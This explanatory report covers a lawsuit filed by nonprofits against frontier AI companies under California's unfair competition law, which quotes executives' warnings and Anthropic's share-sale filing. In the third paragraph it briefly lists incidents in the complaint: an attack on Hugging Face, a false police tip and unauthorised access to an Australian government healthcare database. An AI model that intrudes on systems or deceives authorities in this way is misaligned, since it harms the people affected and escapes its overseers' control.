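The lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 uses the companies' warnings as evidence against them. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, saying that the defendants "are not wrong". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Musk's remark that AI could cause "civilization destruction". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper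 on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Anthropic's filing for its share sale, published two days before the lawsuit. In that filing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, which also covers business practices that break other laws. Their complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Swenson reports that the nonprofits say the companies harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

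A company's own statements can help show that it knew of a danger, but they are much weaker proof that the danger exists. Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement, and the complaint also quotes a remark Altman made in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A prospectus is also an unusual source, because companies list every serious risk in it partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. The incidents in the complaint are better evidence of present danger. They include the attack on Hugging Face, the false police tip and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. But these incidents are closer to ordinary computer intrusion than to extinction, and a judge could respond to them by ordering better containment without freezing the development of new models.

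Executives now face legal risks from their public statements about AI. In their September antitrust suit, subscribers treat executives' support for a slowdown as part of an illegal agreement, while nonprofits use executives' warnings in a separate suit to argue that continuing AI development is unlawful. Company lawyers may well advise executives to say less in essays and interviews. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks, but it does not require private companies to publish such information. Gradualists have particular reason to watch this litigation because their early rules depend on companies disclosing what they know.
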